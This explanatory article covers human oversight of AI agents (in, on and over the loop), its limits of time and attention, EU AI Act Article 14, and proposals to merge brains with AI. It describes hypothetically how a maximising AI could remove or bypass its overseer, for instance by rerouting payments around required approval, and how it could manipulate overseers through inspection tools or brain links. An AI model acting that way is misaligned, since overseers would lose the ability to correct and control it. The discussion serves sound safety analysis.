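# The human in the loop as a safeguard for AI, and the limits of human attention

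## What it means to keep a human in the loop

An automated system has a "human in the loop" when a person takes part in running it, so that the machine does not act on its own output alone. The arrangement has a long history in aviation and weapons, and developers and lawmakers now treat it as a safeguard for AI. People who debate AI safety also ask whether a person in the loop could supply human values if the AI can't be trusted to hold them by itself.

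Keeping a human in the loop usually means giving someone the job of watching, approving or correcting what an AI does, though the link could also be physical, as in proposals to merge a brain with a machine. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when it creates a risk. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person's presence alone doesn't make oversight effective.

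### In, on and over the loop

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a company's accounting software. An agent that pays invoices, for example, reads each bill, matches it to an order, picks a payment date and sends the money.

A human *in* the loop is a person whose judgement an AI agent needs before it can act. If the agent pays bills, for example, it prepares each payment, and a clerk must approve it before any money leaves the account. A human *on* the loop watches payments go out and can block one, but the agent pays by default. A human *over* the loop sets the rules before the agent starts. A manager might tell it to pay only suppliers on a list, to ask about anything above €5,000, and to hold every bill from a supplier whose bank details changed this month.

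A human in the loop differs from a human on the loop in what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the first as a gate and the second as a switch. A payment that nobody attends to is held in the first case and sent in the second. Suppose the agent shows each payment to the clerk for ten minutes and then sends it unless she objects. Baum and Laux argue that this design differs in kind from one that requires her approval, because the payment goes out if she says nothing. The two designs feel much alike, though, and a well-known scale of automation levels places them one step apart.

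Under their definition, a clerk who approves four hundred payments a day without reading any of them is still in the loop, because no payment leaves without her click. The term means only that the process requires a person's action, whether or not that person is paying attention. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same distinction and the view that human oversight in the full sense belongs on the loop. On this view, the clerk is part of the payment process, while oversight requires someone in a position to correct that process. One person can hold both roles, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate design problem.

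Some writers treat working over the loop as its own category, while Baum and Laux count it as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop. The argument for it is that some agents handle too many items for a person to usefully review each one. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that runs a research leader's correspondence continuously, handling dozens of items an hour. If she reviews every action, she is back to making decisions one at a time, which defeats the purpose of having the agent. If she looks only at overall patterns, she will see some harms only after they have happened. They propose that she write down beforehand the rules, values and limits the agent must work within, and the conditions for escalation, under which it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the rules.

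Baum and colleagues present this as a complement to live intervention and list four points where it can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. For the invoice agent, these failures would roughly be that the manager forgets a rule, the agent misreads it, the agent reads it correctly but breaks it anyway, or the manager goes through the logs and misses the breach.

The three positions can coexist in one machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's consent to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, at thresholds a person may have set in advance. Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on the kind of action.

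Human review also differs in how much detail the person sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in its details, while someone shown every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. For example, a manager who approves "pay this month's utility bills" never sees that an account number is wrong, and a clerk who checks each payment may overlook the error after reading three hundred other account numbers that day.

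### Supplying values and catching errors

The person assigned to the agent may be doing either of two jobs. One is to catch errors, such as a bill the agent has paid twice, a fake supplier, or a misplaced decimal point. These are factual errors that anyone with the order and the bank record could find, and quite often a second program could find them too.

The human's other job is to supply values. Say the company is short of cash this month and can pay only one of two genuine bills. One is from a large supplier that offers a discount for early payment. The other is from a self-employed contractor who offers no discount and will have trouble with her rent if the money is late. Who should wait depends on what the company thinks it owes to people, and the answer isn't in any record. If its managers set the agent up to collect discounts, the agent will be following its instructions correctly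 when it makes the contractor wait every month.

Gaube and colleagues include both jobs in their account of oversight: detecting inaccurate outputs and making "normative judgments about justice and fairness". Baum and colleagues draw on a philosophical distinction between proximal and distal reasons that helps separate the two. Proximal reasons lie close to a single action, such as the reason to brake now. Distal reasons are the plans and commitments behind it, such as the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond perfectly to every proximal reason and still fail to serve the distal one, just as the invoice agent can match every bill to its order and still leave the contractor short of money.

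People who hope a human will keep an AI faithful to human values are relying on the second job, which is harder to check than the first. An employer can plant fifty false invoices and count how many the clerk finds, but has no equally simple way to measure the clerk's judgement about who should wait to be paid. A payment that involves a conflict of values also tends to look ordinary, so nothing alerts the clerk to it.

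The judgement must be the person's own as well. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who forms a view alongside the machine from one whose view depends on the machine's account of the case. If the clerk knows the contractor's bill only as a line in the agent's summary marked "not urgent", the agent has already made part of her decision. Even an independent judgement is still one particular person's. The tradition of "meaningful human control", on which Baum and colleagues build, requires a system's behaviour to follow the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but it does not settle which people those are (the clerk, the owners, the contractor).

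### What the person needs

To do either job, a willing person must notice that something calls for a decision, understand it, have time to act, and have the power to stop the action. None of these makes up for the lack of another. For example, a clerk who understands the decision perfectly still can't do the job if she has no time to act.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) treats the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of every kind of oversight, whether the person watches live or reads the logs a week later. It also distinguishes a reviewer who slips from one who lacks the understanding to recognise the failure. Further review helps with slips but not with missing understanding. If nobody in the office knows that a sudden change of bank details can be a sign of fraud, requiring a second signature will not help them recognise it.

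A person can't intervene in time when harm happens faster than they can understand the situation and react, as with an instant bank transfer. Manheim and Homewood call this a speed mismatch. A person may also lack the power to intervene, even when everything else is in place. The clerk may spot the forged bill with minutes to spare but find that her screen only lets her file a report. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight of this sort creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

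Philosophers have drawn up a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that a person oversees effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the power to change what the system does. Epistemic access is knowledge of the system, its state and the available interventions, which covers most of noticing and understanding. Self-control, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains it, includes sustaining attention, which a person needs to keep noticing hour after hour. Fitting intentions are the willingness assumed above. A clerk in league with the forger could notice, understand, and have both time and power, but still pay the bill. The philosophers' list doesn't include time separately, presumably because a person who has run out of time has lost causal power.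 Time deserves its own entry when machines can finish an action in under a second.

### Being there all the time

Some versions of the safeguard call for a person who is "continuously connected" to the AI. If the person's judgement is what keeps the AI's actions acceptable, the person has to be present whenever it acts. The AI works at machine speed, including at night, at weekends and during lunch.

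Staffing one post around the clock takes 24 × 7 = 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time people working 40 hours each. If each person works 46 weeks a year, the figure rises to about 4.7, and if one hour in eight also goes to breaks and handovers, it reaches about 5.4. Keeping a human continuously connected to a single agent therefore takes five or six employees.

A company with one clerk covers 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24%. If the clerk is a gate, the agent can't pay without her approval, so Friday evening's invoices wait until Monday. If she is a switch, the agent pays unless she stops it, and it does so all weekend with nobody watching. Suppliers complain about every delay, but the firm notices the missing oversight only when something goes wrong, so a busy firm will probably come to favour the switch.

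The faster the agent works, the less time a person has to check each payment. If the agent handles 40 payments an hour, in line with the "dozens" that Baum and colleagues imagine, a fully staffed post has 90 seconds for each. A single daytime clerk clearing the week's 6,720 payments has about 21 seconds for each. If a faster agent handles 400 an hour, even the fully staffed post has only 9 seconds for each. Restoring the 90 seconds would take ten posts and at least 42 people, which would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

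Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision, coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose the clerk on the loop covers 24% of the week, spots 80% of the bad payments made while she is watching, and stops or recovers 90% of those. (The last two figures are invented, and generous.) The product is 0.24 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 17%. Round-the-clock staffing would raise it to 72% if the night shift were as alert as the day shift and everyone stayed as alert in the eighth hour as in the first. Neither is likely, since people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them the longer they watch. The calculation also assumes that bad payments are spread evenly over the week, but a fraudster who knows the clerk's hours will make them when she is away.

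The main attraction of working over the loop is that rules written in advance apply at all hours. This reduces the staffing problem but doesn't solve it, because somebody still has to respond when the agent escalates.

### Who relies on it, and what EU law requires

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that policymakers, developers and the companies that use AI are all coming to treat human oversight as a priority. Makers of chatbots tell users to check the answers, and makers of agents design them to ask users for approval as they work. The person in the loop is therefore usually the user, who is trying to get something else done. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users have inherited several duties at once: preventing harm, as in aviation; authorising consequential actions, as with autonomous weapons; and giving feedback that developers can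 use to train the next model. Meanwhile, agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

The best-known legal version is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

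- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The article covers noticing, understanding and the power to stop, but it doesn't explicitly mention time. It sets no minimum for how long a person must have with each decision, and no limit on how many decisions one person may face. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet such requirements at each decision point. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming a psychological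 bias in a statute. The duty the statute creates is modest, since a person can be fully aware of a bias and still have it.

Most of the listed powers are those of a human on the loop, who can override a system that otherwise runs. Article 14 also requires human approval before action in one area, the use of high-risk systems for remote biometric identification. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

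These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer through a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Annex III includes employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An agent that pays suppliers does not obviously fall under any of those headings, so Article 14 may well not cover the office agents that now ask their users for approval.

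Under the amending regulation, the high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private firm's hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years before Article 14 required that someone be able to stop it.

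## Proposals to join a human mind to an AI

Proposals for a "merge" would join a human brain and an AI so closely that they act as a single mind. The hope is that nobody would then have to sit beside the AI and supervise it. The two would be connected through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain and in some cases also stimulates it. Present devices let some paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm. This is far short of a merge, so most of the arguments below concern a machine that nobody has built.

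### From Turney to Merge Labs

Peter Turney, an AI researcher at Canada's National Research Council, suggested wiring a person's brain to a super-intelligent machine in *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), a short article for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association. "If the link is strong enough, there is no issue of control," he wrote, because brain and computer would be one entity and it would make no sense to ask which controlled which. He had found a weakness in each of the other methods he considered, such as threatening to destroy the machine, giving it Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, capping its intelligence by law or programming it to love people. Turney spent two paragraphs on the brain link and referred readers to a science-fiction novel for a picture of it. The only drawback he mentioned was that most people would probably consider the result inhuman.

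The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects people to begin with brain-computer interfaces and go on to tiny robots inside the brain that add to its intelligence, according to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for avoiding disaster from AI at or above the human level. In the last step, they would upload themselves, copying the information in their brains to a computer so that their minds run there.

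Two well-known versions date from 2017. In *The Merge*, a blog post he wrote while working on OpenAI, Sam Altman argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He uses the word loosely, and a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. He thinks it has already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel.

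Elon Musk had by then started Neuralink, which develops brain implants, and he explained his reasons to the blogger Tim Urban, who set them out in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. In Urban's simplified picture, the brain has two layers, a limbic system that produces hunger and fear and a cortex that does most of the thinking. Musk wants to add a digital third layer that connects the person to an AI in the cloud. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and Musk expects them to think of the AI's ideas as their own in the same way. Disagreeing with the AI about a plan would feel like arguing with yourself. Urban writes that he grasped this idea one night, lost his understanding of it the next day while explaining it to a friend, and has gone back and forth ever since.

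Musk thinks that whether an AI is part of you or just something you use depends on bandwidth (the amount of information that passes per second). Teslarati reports that he compared typing, at about 10 bits per second, with a computer, at a trillion bits per second. He said a faster interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

In January 2026 OpenAI joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, a brain-interface start-up. Bloomberg put the round at $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the start-up's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". OpenAI invested on the grounds that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express what they intend. Turney and Musk's claim is about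 control rather than usefulness, so it needs a separate argument.

### The case for having no second party

A supervisor can miss things, be deceived or intervene too late because she and the AI are separate. She knows only what it shows her, and its goals may differ from hers. If they were one mind, these failures could not happen. A person doesn't supervise her own brain when she pays an invoice. She may still pay the wrong one, but the mistake is her own, and so are the values behind it. In a joined mind, one party would no longer have to catch the other's errors or supply its values.

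Musk told Urban that the more separate AI is from people, the more it is "other" and the more likely it is to turn on them. He doesn't see how anyone could make sure that separate and vastly more intelligent AIs had goals compatible with people's interests, so he proposes joining human minds to AI.

Musk also makes a political argument that doesn't require a perfect join. If everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, billions of people would each hold a little of the world's AI power, and no company or dictator could easily take all of it. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him calling this "a sort of democratization of intelligence". More recently, the newsletter Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* listed an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" among the breakthroughs people will need to keep their collective grasp on the world. The argument is reasonable as a way to share power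 among people, but it assumes that each person would control her own AI, which is the point in dispute.

So the case depends on what makes two things one mind. The "extended mind" thesis in philosophy helps the proponents, because it holds that an outside object can become part of a person's mind. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) gives the philosopher Andy Clark's conditions for this. The object must be reliably available and regularly used, its information must be easy to access, and the person must accept that information more or less automatically. An implant could meet all of these conditions.

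Clark's test, however, requires a person to accept the AI's output automatically, so a clerk who has merged with an AI by this test no longer checks it. This is harmless if the AI already shares her goals, but otherwise she has become an overseer who approves everything. The merge was supposed to remove the need for an AI with the right goals, but a merge of this kind depends on having one.

### Four ways to build the link

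The pseudonymous writer niplav looked for an explanation of how merging would work, found none, and set out the possibilities in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. The possibilities amount to four designs, which differ in where the person's values enter and what the person must attend to. Suppose that the clerk who oversees a company's invoice-paying agent gets an implant.

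In the first design, her reactions become the AI's reward, the score it tries to raise. The AI shows her possible outcomes, such as "discount collected, contractor paid three weeks late". The implant records how desirable she finds each one, and the AI looks for the actions most likely to bring about those she rates highest. Her values enter the process when she reacts to an outcome, so she has to consider each one carefully, including anything its description leaves out. She doesn't see how the AI intends to bring the outcome about.

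*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes two variants that participants suggested. In one, an AI would test people's responses to hypothetical actions in real time. The other would measure well-being across whole populations and later build the results into AI systems.

But a reaction is not the same as a judgement. If the contractor writes a rude email, the clerk may feel a flash of annoyance, and an AI that learns from that flash will make the contractor wait. niplav doubts that the brain stores a person's ultimate values separately from her habits and her means of pursuing them, at least in a form that a machine could use. Erler and Müller similarly worry that brain-controlled devices might act on an "automatic" thought that the person barely controls. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat a warning that a machine built to satisfy preferences might alter people's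 brains until their preferences were easy to satisfy. An implant that can stimulate the brain as well as read it would give the machine a way to do so.

In the second design, the clerk follows the AI's reasoning as it happens and approves or rejects it. niplav connects this with "approval-directed" agents, which choose the action their overseer would approve of instead of pursuing an outcome. With a fast enough link, she might notice when the agent starts to consider delaying every supplier too small to complain, or when it hides one line of thought inside another. Her values enter at every step, so this design requires the most attention from her, and she has to keep up with the AI for as long as it runs. As AI systems improve, their concepts may also become harder to translate into human ones.

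In the third design, the clerk does part of the thinking herself. The designers find the component most likely to go wrong, probably long-term planning, and give that work to a person with an implant. The AI handles only the short steps. The clerk would decide how the company treats small suppliers over the next year, and the agent would match bills to orders. Her values shape the agent's work through the plan, which is all she has to attend to. Her mind is less likely to wander because she is making the plan rather than watching someone else make it. However, short steps can add up to something nobody planned. The design also assumes that engineers can find the planning inside an AI and remove it, which may not be possible in a system that has no separate planning part.

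The fourth design lets the clerk override the AI's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. This makes her a human on the loop who can stop the AI faster. Her values affect what the AI does only when she steps in, but she has to watch all the time to know when to do so. niplav includes the design "as a matter of completeness" and expects an AI to have strong reason to remove the override. That objection applies to some extent to every design here.

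None of the four strictly needs an implant. The clerk could use a keyboard to rate outcomes, read a log of the agent's reasoning, write the plan or stop a payment, and niplav argues that a person at a keyboard can probably do everything a person with a brain link can, only more slowly.

### Brain data as training material

Robert Long, in an analysis that niplav calls excellent, separates three things that brain interfaces might do for AI safety: make people more intelligent, merge them with AI, or aid alignment by giving AI systems more and better information about what people value. The third use is more modest and doesn't require anyone to merge with AI.

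Developers already train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. A rating may be only a click that marks one answer as better than another. A recording of the rater's brain while she reads might also show that she found an answer funny, or correct but slightly creepy, and the developer could train the system on both the rating and the recording. Because her values enter during training, she only has to attend to a sample of answers, in sessions of ordinary length, and can then stop. The proposal needs a device that reads the brain but not one that writes to it.

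This proposal gives up the main attraction of a merge, because no human is connected when the AI acts. Someone also has to work out which signal means "creepy", presumably by asking people how they feel while recording them, so the recordings will at first depend on the same self-reports they are supposed to improve on. The recordings should be compared with a rating from one to ten or a sentence of comment rather than with a click, since both also carry more information than a click and take almost no effort to give.

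The 2023 workshop considered a similar idea, on the grounds that texts and images capture only a tiny fraction of people's intentions and values. Its 16 participants sorted the possible uses of brain technology into six groups and ranked them. They judged the approaches with the most potential to help alignment to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop. "Cyborgism", which interleaves human and AI thinking and so comes close to a merge, was an exception. The workshop's summary describes it as hard and slow to develop, without a matching benefit if it succeeded. These opinions came from small, self-selected groups in a two-hour meeting, so they are weak evidence about the technology, but they do show that specialists interested enough to attend did not rate the merge-like option highly.

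### What a faster link buys

The simplest objection is that nobody has said what a merge is. niplav finds it worrying that someone built a company on a vision with no clearly stated path to success. Erler and Müller find the details of Musk's plan "much less clear" than his reasons for it.

When Urban pointed out that a computer would think far faster than even a person with a brain link, Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve everything, but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction. It would be unfair to demand a blueprint, since new technologies often start out vague. But Musk's reply holds only if each increase in bandwidth makes people safer, and niplav's central argument is that it may not.

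The argument is that a brain link speeds up human supervision by a fixed factor, while the AI keeps improving. Say the clerk can check 40 of the 400 steps the agent takes in an hour, or 10%. An implant doubles her speed, so she checks 80, or 20%. If the company then installs a new agent that takes 800 steps an hour, she is back to checking 10%, even with the implant.

More generally, if the link makes her *k* times faster and the AI's speed doubles every *T* years, her advantage lasts *T* × log₂ *k* years. If the AI's speed doubles every year (an invented figure), a link that makes her twice as fast gives her an advantage for one year, and a link that makes her a thousand times faster gives her one that lasts about ten. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that a faster connection makes the whole person faster. A clerk who receives invoices a thousand times faster still has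 to understand them. By Musk's own figures, a link that improved on typing by a factor of a million would carry 10 million bits per second, and the computer at the other end would still be 100,000 times faster.

The best reply is that ten years is a long time, and a temporary advantage may be what researchers need if they are close to a real solution. niplav concedes that a large enough difference in quantity can become a difference in quality. But the people who build more powerful AI can buy implants too, so both sides speed up together unless a group that cares about safety gets the technology first and keeps it to itself. After weighing these arguments, niplav became somewhat more favourable to such research, raising the estimate of its expected value by a factor of about 1.5, but still preferred work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems.

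### The human share of a joined mind

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis thinks that joining a human mind to an AI would be pointless even if engineers managed it. A computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part would be insignificant, and the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil agrees, although he supports connecting brains to computers, and expects it to keep people level with AI for only a couple of additional decades. If the two halves start out equal and the machine half doubles every two years (another invented figure), after twenty years the brain does one part in 1,025 of the processing, or just under 0.1%.

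A small part of a system can still control it, though. In Urban's account, the limbic system is much less intelligent than the cortex but often overrides it. If hunger can direct the cortex, perhaps the cortex could direct an AI. niplav calls the comparison leaky, because the brain's layers don't resemble a person joined to a more intelligent optimiser with its own goals. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together and die together, unlike a cloud service and the customers who connect to it.

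To be in charge, the brain would also have to understand enough of what the machine is doing to agree to it. Kenta Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, expresses the limit on this consent mathematically. Let Φ_H be the amount of information the brain can process, and I_flow the amount that passes between brain and machine when they work on a decision together. The brain has to handle that flow, so I_flow ≤ Φ_H. The capacity for genuine consent is a function *g*(Φ_H, I_flow) that rises with both quantities, so it can't exceed *g*(Φ_H, Φ_H). A more powerful machine can't raise this limit, because it depends only on how much information the brain can process.

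The result depends on Kitamura's explicit assumption that whatever determines whether consent is valid must happen in the person's own brain. Anyone who believes the machine has become part of the person will reject this assumption, and without it the limit disappears. The mathematics therefore shows where the dispute with Turney lies but doesn't settle it. Kitamura proposes to overcome the limit by enlarging the brain with organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. But Kitamura also assumes that adding more tissue increases the risk to the person's identity, so the enlargement may change who is giving consent.

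The bottleneck would also matter commercially. The person becomes the one holding the pair back once the AI is stronger at most of the work. A company whose agent waits for a clerk's brain will then lose business to one whose agent doesn't, so niplav expects AI-only systems to outcompete joined ones. A law could require every company to keep the human part, but much of the protection would then come from the law.

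### Whether the AI would keep its human

niplav's objection about removal assumes that the AI is a maximiser, a system that always picks the action expected to produce the most of some quantity. Imagine that the invoice agent maximises early-payment discounts. A clerk who can override it will sometimes give up a discount so that the contractor gets paid. Plans in which she can't interfere therefore score higher than plans in which she can, and the agent will choose one of them if it finds one. It doesn't need to bear her any ill will. Nor does it need to do anything dramatic, since moving the payments to an account that doesn't require her approval would be enough.

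The same reasoning applies to almost any quantity the clerk might sometimes want less of. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI already shares the person's values or isn't a maximiser. If the AI already shares those values, the merge isn't what makes it safe.

One reply is that the AI may not be a maximiser. niplav assumes that it is because the mathematical descriptions of other kinds of AI are unsatisfactory, but that isn't a reason to think that real systems are maximisers. An AI that follows instructions without pushing any quantity to the limit would have less reason to get rid of anyone. But then the kind of AI matters more than the link, since the same AI would also be safer if a person used it through a keyboard.

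The designers could also make the person indispensable, as the planning design does. An agent that relies on the clerk for its plans couldn't plan if it removed her. This protects her only until the agent can get plans elsewhere, perhaps by learning from the years of plans she has supplied.

The objection concerns an AI with an interest in removing its human. Turney answers that a complete fusion would contain no such AI, only one mind with one set of goals. This might be right if fusion happened all at once, but in the versions people propose, it happens gradually. Musk, for example, describes a customised AI in the cloud and a connection that gets faster over time. At every stage before the last there are still two systems, and if their goals differ, the more capable one has reason to stop the process before it is complete. An AI that let the fusion go ahead would have to be one that people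 could already trust with a great deal.

### Reading the brain and writing to it

An AI that can't remove its human overseer might steer her instead, and a brain link could make this easier. Musk imagines the AI's answer arriving as your own thought, which would require the device to put information into the brain as well as take it out. niplav points out that people have long experience of others trying to talk them into things. Nothing comparable has prepared the brain for direct manipulation of its neurons. Designers could limit the AI to a few bits of information and a few regions of the brain, but each limit would make the link less useful.

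Outsiders could abuse the same channel. Erler and Müller distinguish between stealing brain data, taking over a device that a brain controls, and taking over the signals going into the brain. They write that the last would violate a person's "mental integrity". Urban is enthusiastic about most of the technology, but he calls his paragraph on this subject the scariest in his essay. He writes that a hacker might change your vote, and you would feel strongly about the candidate without knowing that anything had happened. He expects a large "brain security" industry to develop in response.

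Security might keep out the hacker, but it wouldn't protect against the AI at the other end of the link, which has permission to be there. A person who wonders whether a thought is hers can judge by little except whether it feels like hers, and in Musk's design the AI's contributions are supposed to feel that way.

A better reply is to build a link that only reads from the brain. niplav accepts that this would remove the danger of direct takeover, though the AI would still learn about human psychology faster. A read-only link would also be enough for most supervision, because reactions, vetoes and plans all travel from the brain to the machine, and the supervisor can look at the AI's side on a screen. The AI could still try to manipulate people through the screen. niplav imagines one that arranges its internals so that inspection tools display something designed to move the people using them,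 such as signs that it is suffering. Still, people have some practice at doubting what they see on a screen. The drawback of a read-only link is that it doesn't merge the person with the AI, because nothing from the AI arrives as the person's own thought.

### Whether her values would stay the same

The person's values could also change unintentionally. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that joining a brain to programs very unlike it could substantially change how the original brain works, and that even smaller differences might lead to "cyborg values", distinct from ordinary human ones. They also report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that if add-ons that alter people's values also make them more effective, those who accept the add-ons may outcompete those who refuse.

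Altman's essay gives a mild example of a machine influencing a person. As evidence that the merge has begun, he writes that he has a very hard time resisting what algorithms steer him to do and that he was extremely addicted to the internet until he made an effort to stop. This is a reason to take the merge seriously, as he intends, but a safeguard requires the person to influence the machine. AI systems can also shift people's opinions in ordinary conversation, without an implant. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* goes further and interprets his good outcome as "the complete disappearance of humanity". Whether that is right depends on whether a merged person still counts as human. Altman's essay doesn't settle this, and says only that people must work out "what a successful merge looks like".

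Sotala and Yampolskiy, drawing on earlier work by Sotala, offer the best reply to these worries. How far someone's values change should depend on what she is joined to. In principle, engineers could build a prosthetic extension that uses the same basic architecture as the brain and gradually grows into it. A person who extended her intelligence this way might stay roughly human-like and keep her original values. People already change a good deal between the ages of five and forty, and most still see themselves as the same person.

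The reply requires a brain-like extension, though, rather than the cloud-based AI that Musk described. Some people in the field think that the gap between brains and AI is narrowing. In *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), a December interview, the interviewer asked about research suggesting that brains and AI systems work more alike than people had believed, and Hodak spoke of a "really interesting drawing together". If that is right, a brain-like extension may be less remote than it was in 2015. But two systems that process information in similar ways can still have different goals, as people do.

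In their introduction, Sotala and Yampolskiy list "merging with machines" among the most promising medium-term proposals, but the section they refer to covers every way of enhancing human abilities, and there they favour uploading over brain links. An upload could run on faster hardware, whereas people whose brains were still partly biological "would be bottlenecked by the speed of the biological component". They see even uploading as a way to gain time, since AI systems would probably outperform uploads in every field eventually.

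The biggest obstacle to merging a human mind with an AI may be a lack of time. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that it is much easier to work out how flight works and build a Boeing 747 than to upgrade a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it healthy throughout. Brain hardware also requires surgery or new physics, and then regulatory approval, so participants in the 2023 workshop feared that the most useful devices would arrive after human-level AI.

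Musk told Urban in 2017 that superintelligence shouldn't get too far ahead of the merge between humans and AI, and that people without disabilities would be able to use an interface in about 8 to 10 years, or between 2025 and 2027. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI*, in July 2026, he said he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to no longer be in control in ten. He also proposed a way for rival AI laboratories to review one another's most advanced models, so that a second party would again do the checking.

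## What brain implants and brain signals can tell a machine

Proposals to merge brains with machines depend on a link that carries far more information than a keyboard can. Nobody has built one, but surgeons have put simpler implants into dozens of people with paralysis, and researchers have used electrodes on the scalp to let people correct robots without moving. Some of these experiments are small working versions of designs that niplav sketched, in which a person's reaction becomes an AI's reward or overrides its choice.

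### Implants in 2026

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the activity of neurons there, and software turns it into commands for a computer.

Neuralink announced 21 participants in January 2026. By November it had more than 30, Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a maker normally needs before it can ask to sell a device. The regulator has not approved the implant.

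People use Neuralink's brain implant to control computers, phones and robotic arms. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026) describes a medical student who has his implant on for up to 17 hours a day, a woman who took up digital art after twenty years of paralysis, and a man who fed himself with a robotic arm. A participant at first moves the cursor by trying to move his hand, but after a few minutes he stops thinking about the hand.

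The company measures control in bits per second. In the usual test, a participant selects one highlighted cell after another in an on-screen grid. The standard formula for this rate is *B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *W*) / *t*, where *N* is the number of cells, *C* and *W* are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and *t* is the time in seconds. On a grid of 900 cells, each correct selection adds about 9.8 bits.

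Neuralink's best published rate is 11.32 bits per second, which would mean about 69 correct selections a minute on such a grid. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that a participant known as P15 set this record, beating the company's previous best of 10.39. Able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse, by Neuralink's own figures. The article cautions that laboratories use different tasks and formulas, and that the record comes from the company's own technical post.

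The same post reported progress on recalibration, a problem that matters more for daily use. Neural signals drift, so participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their devices. Neuralink trained new software on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' recordings, and some participants now need only about ten minutes a week.

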